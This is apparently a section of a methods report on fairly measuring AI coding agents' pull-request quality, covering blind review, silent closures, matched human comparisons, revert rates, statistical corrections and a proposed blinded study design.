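Blind review removes the most serious problem, since a reviewer who doesn't know who wrote a contribution can't reward concealment. METR paid its maintainers by the hour, with a bonus if peers rated their reviews highly. Human-written controls, such as the golden patches, add to the expense, and METR had maintainers review only half of them to save time. The maintainers also saw the same issue several times with different solutions, which could have made them harsher or more lenient, so METR spread the solutions over separate rounds. It found no sign of such an effect.

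Reading the reasons for refusals takes less work because the records already exist. But the reasons can be missing or ambiguous, as the disagreements among studies of rejected PRs show. Writing the standards in advance avoids this problem but takes much more work. At the rate that Lu and colleagues report, FrontierCode's 150 tasks took more than 6,000 hours in total.

Peralta and colleagues recommend treating silent closures separately or leaving them out. Leaving them out is safe only if silently closed PRs resemble the others, and it creates a new bias if silent merges stay in. For example, an agent with 50 merged PRs (40 of them silent) and 50 closed PRs (30 of them silent) would have a merge rate of 50%. Excluding only the silent closures would raise it to 71% (50 of 70), while excluding the silent merges as well would lower it to 33% (10 of 30).

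Giving a range for the share of rejections that were the agent's fault avoids having to guess the reasons for unexplained ones. In the same researchers' sample, the agent was clearly at fault in 35.7% of rejections, and another 33.1% had no visible reason. The true share therefore lies between 35.7%, if the agent was at fault in none of the unexplained cases, and 68.8%, if it was at fault in all of them. The range is 24% to 55% for Devin and 48% to 83% for Codex. Because these ranges overlap, the data don't show which agent was at fault more often, even if the difference looks large in the explained cases.

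Matched comparisons pair each agent PR with a similar human one. *VeeReview* (2026), a study of how well PRs test what they build, started with 3,760 agent PRs and found no suitable human match for 2,194. After other exclusions, 1,454 pairs remained, covering 39% of the agent PRs. The unmatched PRs may well be those where agents do something people rarely do. As Farrag points out, undisclosed agent work among the human PRs would also make the two groups look more alike.

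Comparing two agents fairly also requires projects that use both. Of the 392 repositories in one of Russo's analyses, only 107 had PRs from more than one agent. Outcomes need to be recorded up to the same date, too. Russo collected the human outcomes 11 months after the agents' records ended, which left much more time for people's PRs to be decided. When the same cut-off was applied to both groups, 8.1% of the decided human PRs counted as still open.

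Experiments that randomise labels can supply the numbers needed to correct an agent's score, though they don't produce the score themselves. If an experiment with patches of known quality gives *g* and *b* for each label, and every PR gets a decision, rearranging the model gives *q* = (merge rate − *b*) / (*g* − *b*). Agent A then scores (0.52 − 0.10) / 0.60 = 70% and Agent B scores (0.57 − 0.15) / 0.70 = 60%, which restores the correct order. But the result is sensitive to errors in *g* and *b*. If the experiment had given a *g* of 75% instead of 70% for AI-labelled code, A's estimate would fall to 65%, halving its lead over B.

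Later reverts, in which a project undoes a merged change, provide a check on code after it is merged. Greptile's *April 2026 update* (2026), a dashboard from a company that sells AI code review, reports that projects reverted 2.72 of every 1,000 merged human PRs, 1.19 of Codex's and 3.50 of Devin's. Devin's higher rate rests on about 39 reverts among 11,131 PRs, and its margin of error (roughly 2.4 to 4.6) includes the human rate. Distinguishing true rates of 2.7 and 3.5 per 1,000 with the usual 80% chance of success would take about 80,000 merged PRs in each group. Reverts also miss bugs that nobody notices or that someone fixes with another change, and projects that merge without review may be slow to notice bugs.

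### A design for a fair study

No single correction fixes every problem, but one experiment could combine several of them. It would aim to measure the quality of agents' contributions as maintainers judge them, separately from the agents' reputation.

The researchers would recruit at least two maintainers from each of a dozen or so projects and choose recent issues whose solutions aren't public. Some issues should have no good patch, because they duplicate other work, ask for something the project has decided against, or are too vague to act on. On these issues, an agent would get credit for asking a sensible question or declining to submit. Several agents and some human contributors would work on the same issues with the same information, including the project's past discussions. The human patches would be first drafts, so that neither side benefits from earlier review.

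Each patch would go into a private copy of the project with working CI. The researchers would remove names, co-author lines and product footers but leave the code unchanged. Two maintainers would review each patch independently, in random order, without knowing who wrote it. They would decide whether to merge it, choose their main reason from a fixed list, and only then guess whether a person or an AI wrote it. The contributor would get one chance to address the comments before a second verdict, which would show how well agents respond to criticism.

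The researchers would mix in some patches they know to be good and some with a serious fault added on purpose. These would provide estimates of *g* and *b*, so the study could correct for maintainers who accept bad work or refuse good work. In a smaller, separate part of the study, reviewers would first agree that some information might be false, then see randomly assigned labels. That part would measure the provenance penalty without affecting the main scores.

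The study would take a lot of reviewing time. Suppose reviewers accept 85% of good patches and 15% of bad ones. An agent whose patches are good 70% of the time would then have an acceptance rate of 64%, compared with 57% for an agent whose patches are good 60% of the time. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 760 independent reviews per agent, or about 250 hours at 20 minutes per review. Having both agents solve the same issues would reduce the number somewhat. Distinguishing 70% from 50% would take only about 190 reviews per agent.

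Researchers should report the results separately for each project, next to those of the human contributors, and give a range wherever reviewers reached no decision. Maintainers could then submit the patches they liked to the real projects, disclosing who or what wrote them, and the researchers could track those patches for a year. There would be too few reverts to rank the agents, but each one would point to something that careful reviewers had missed.
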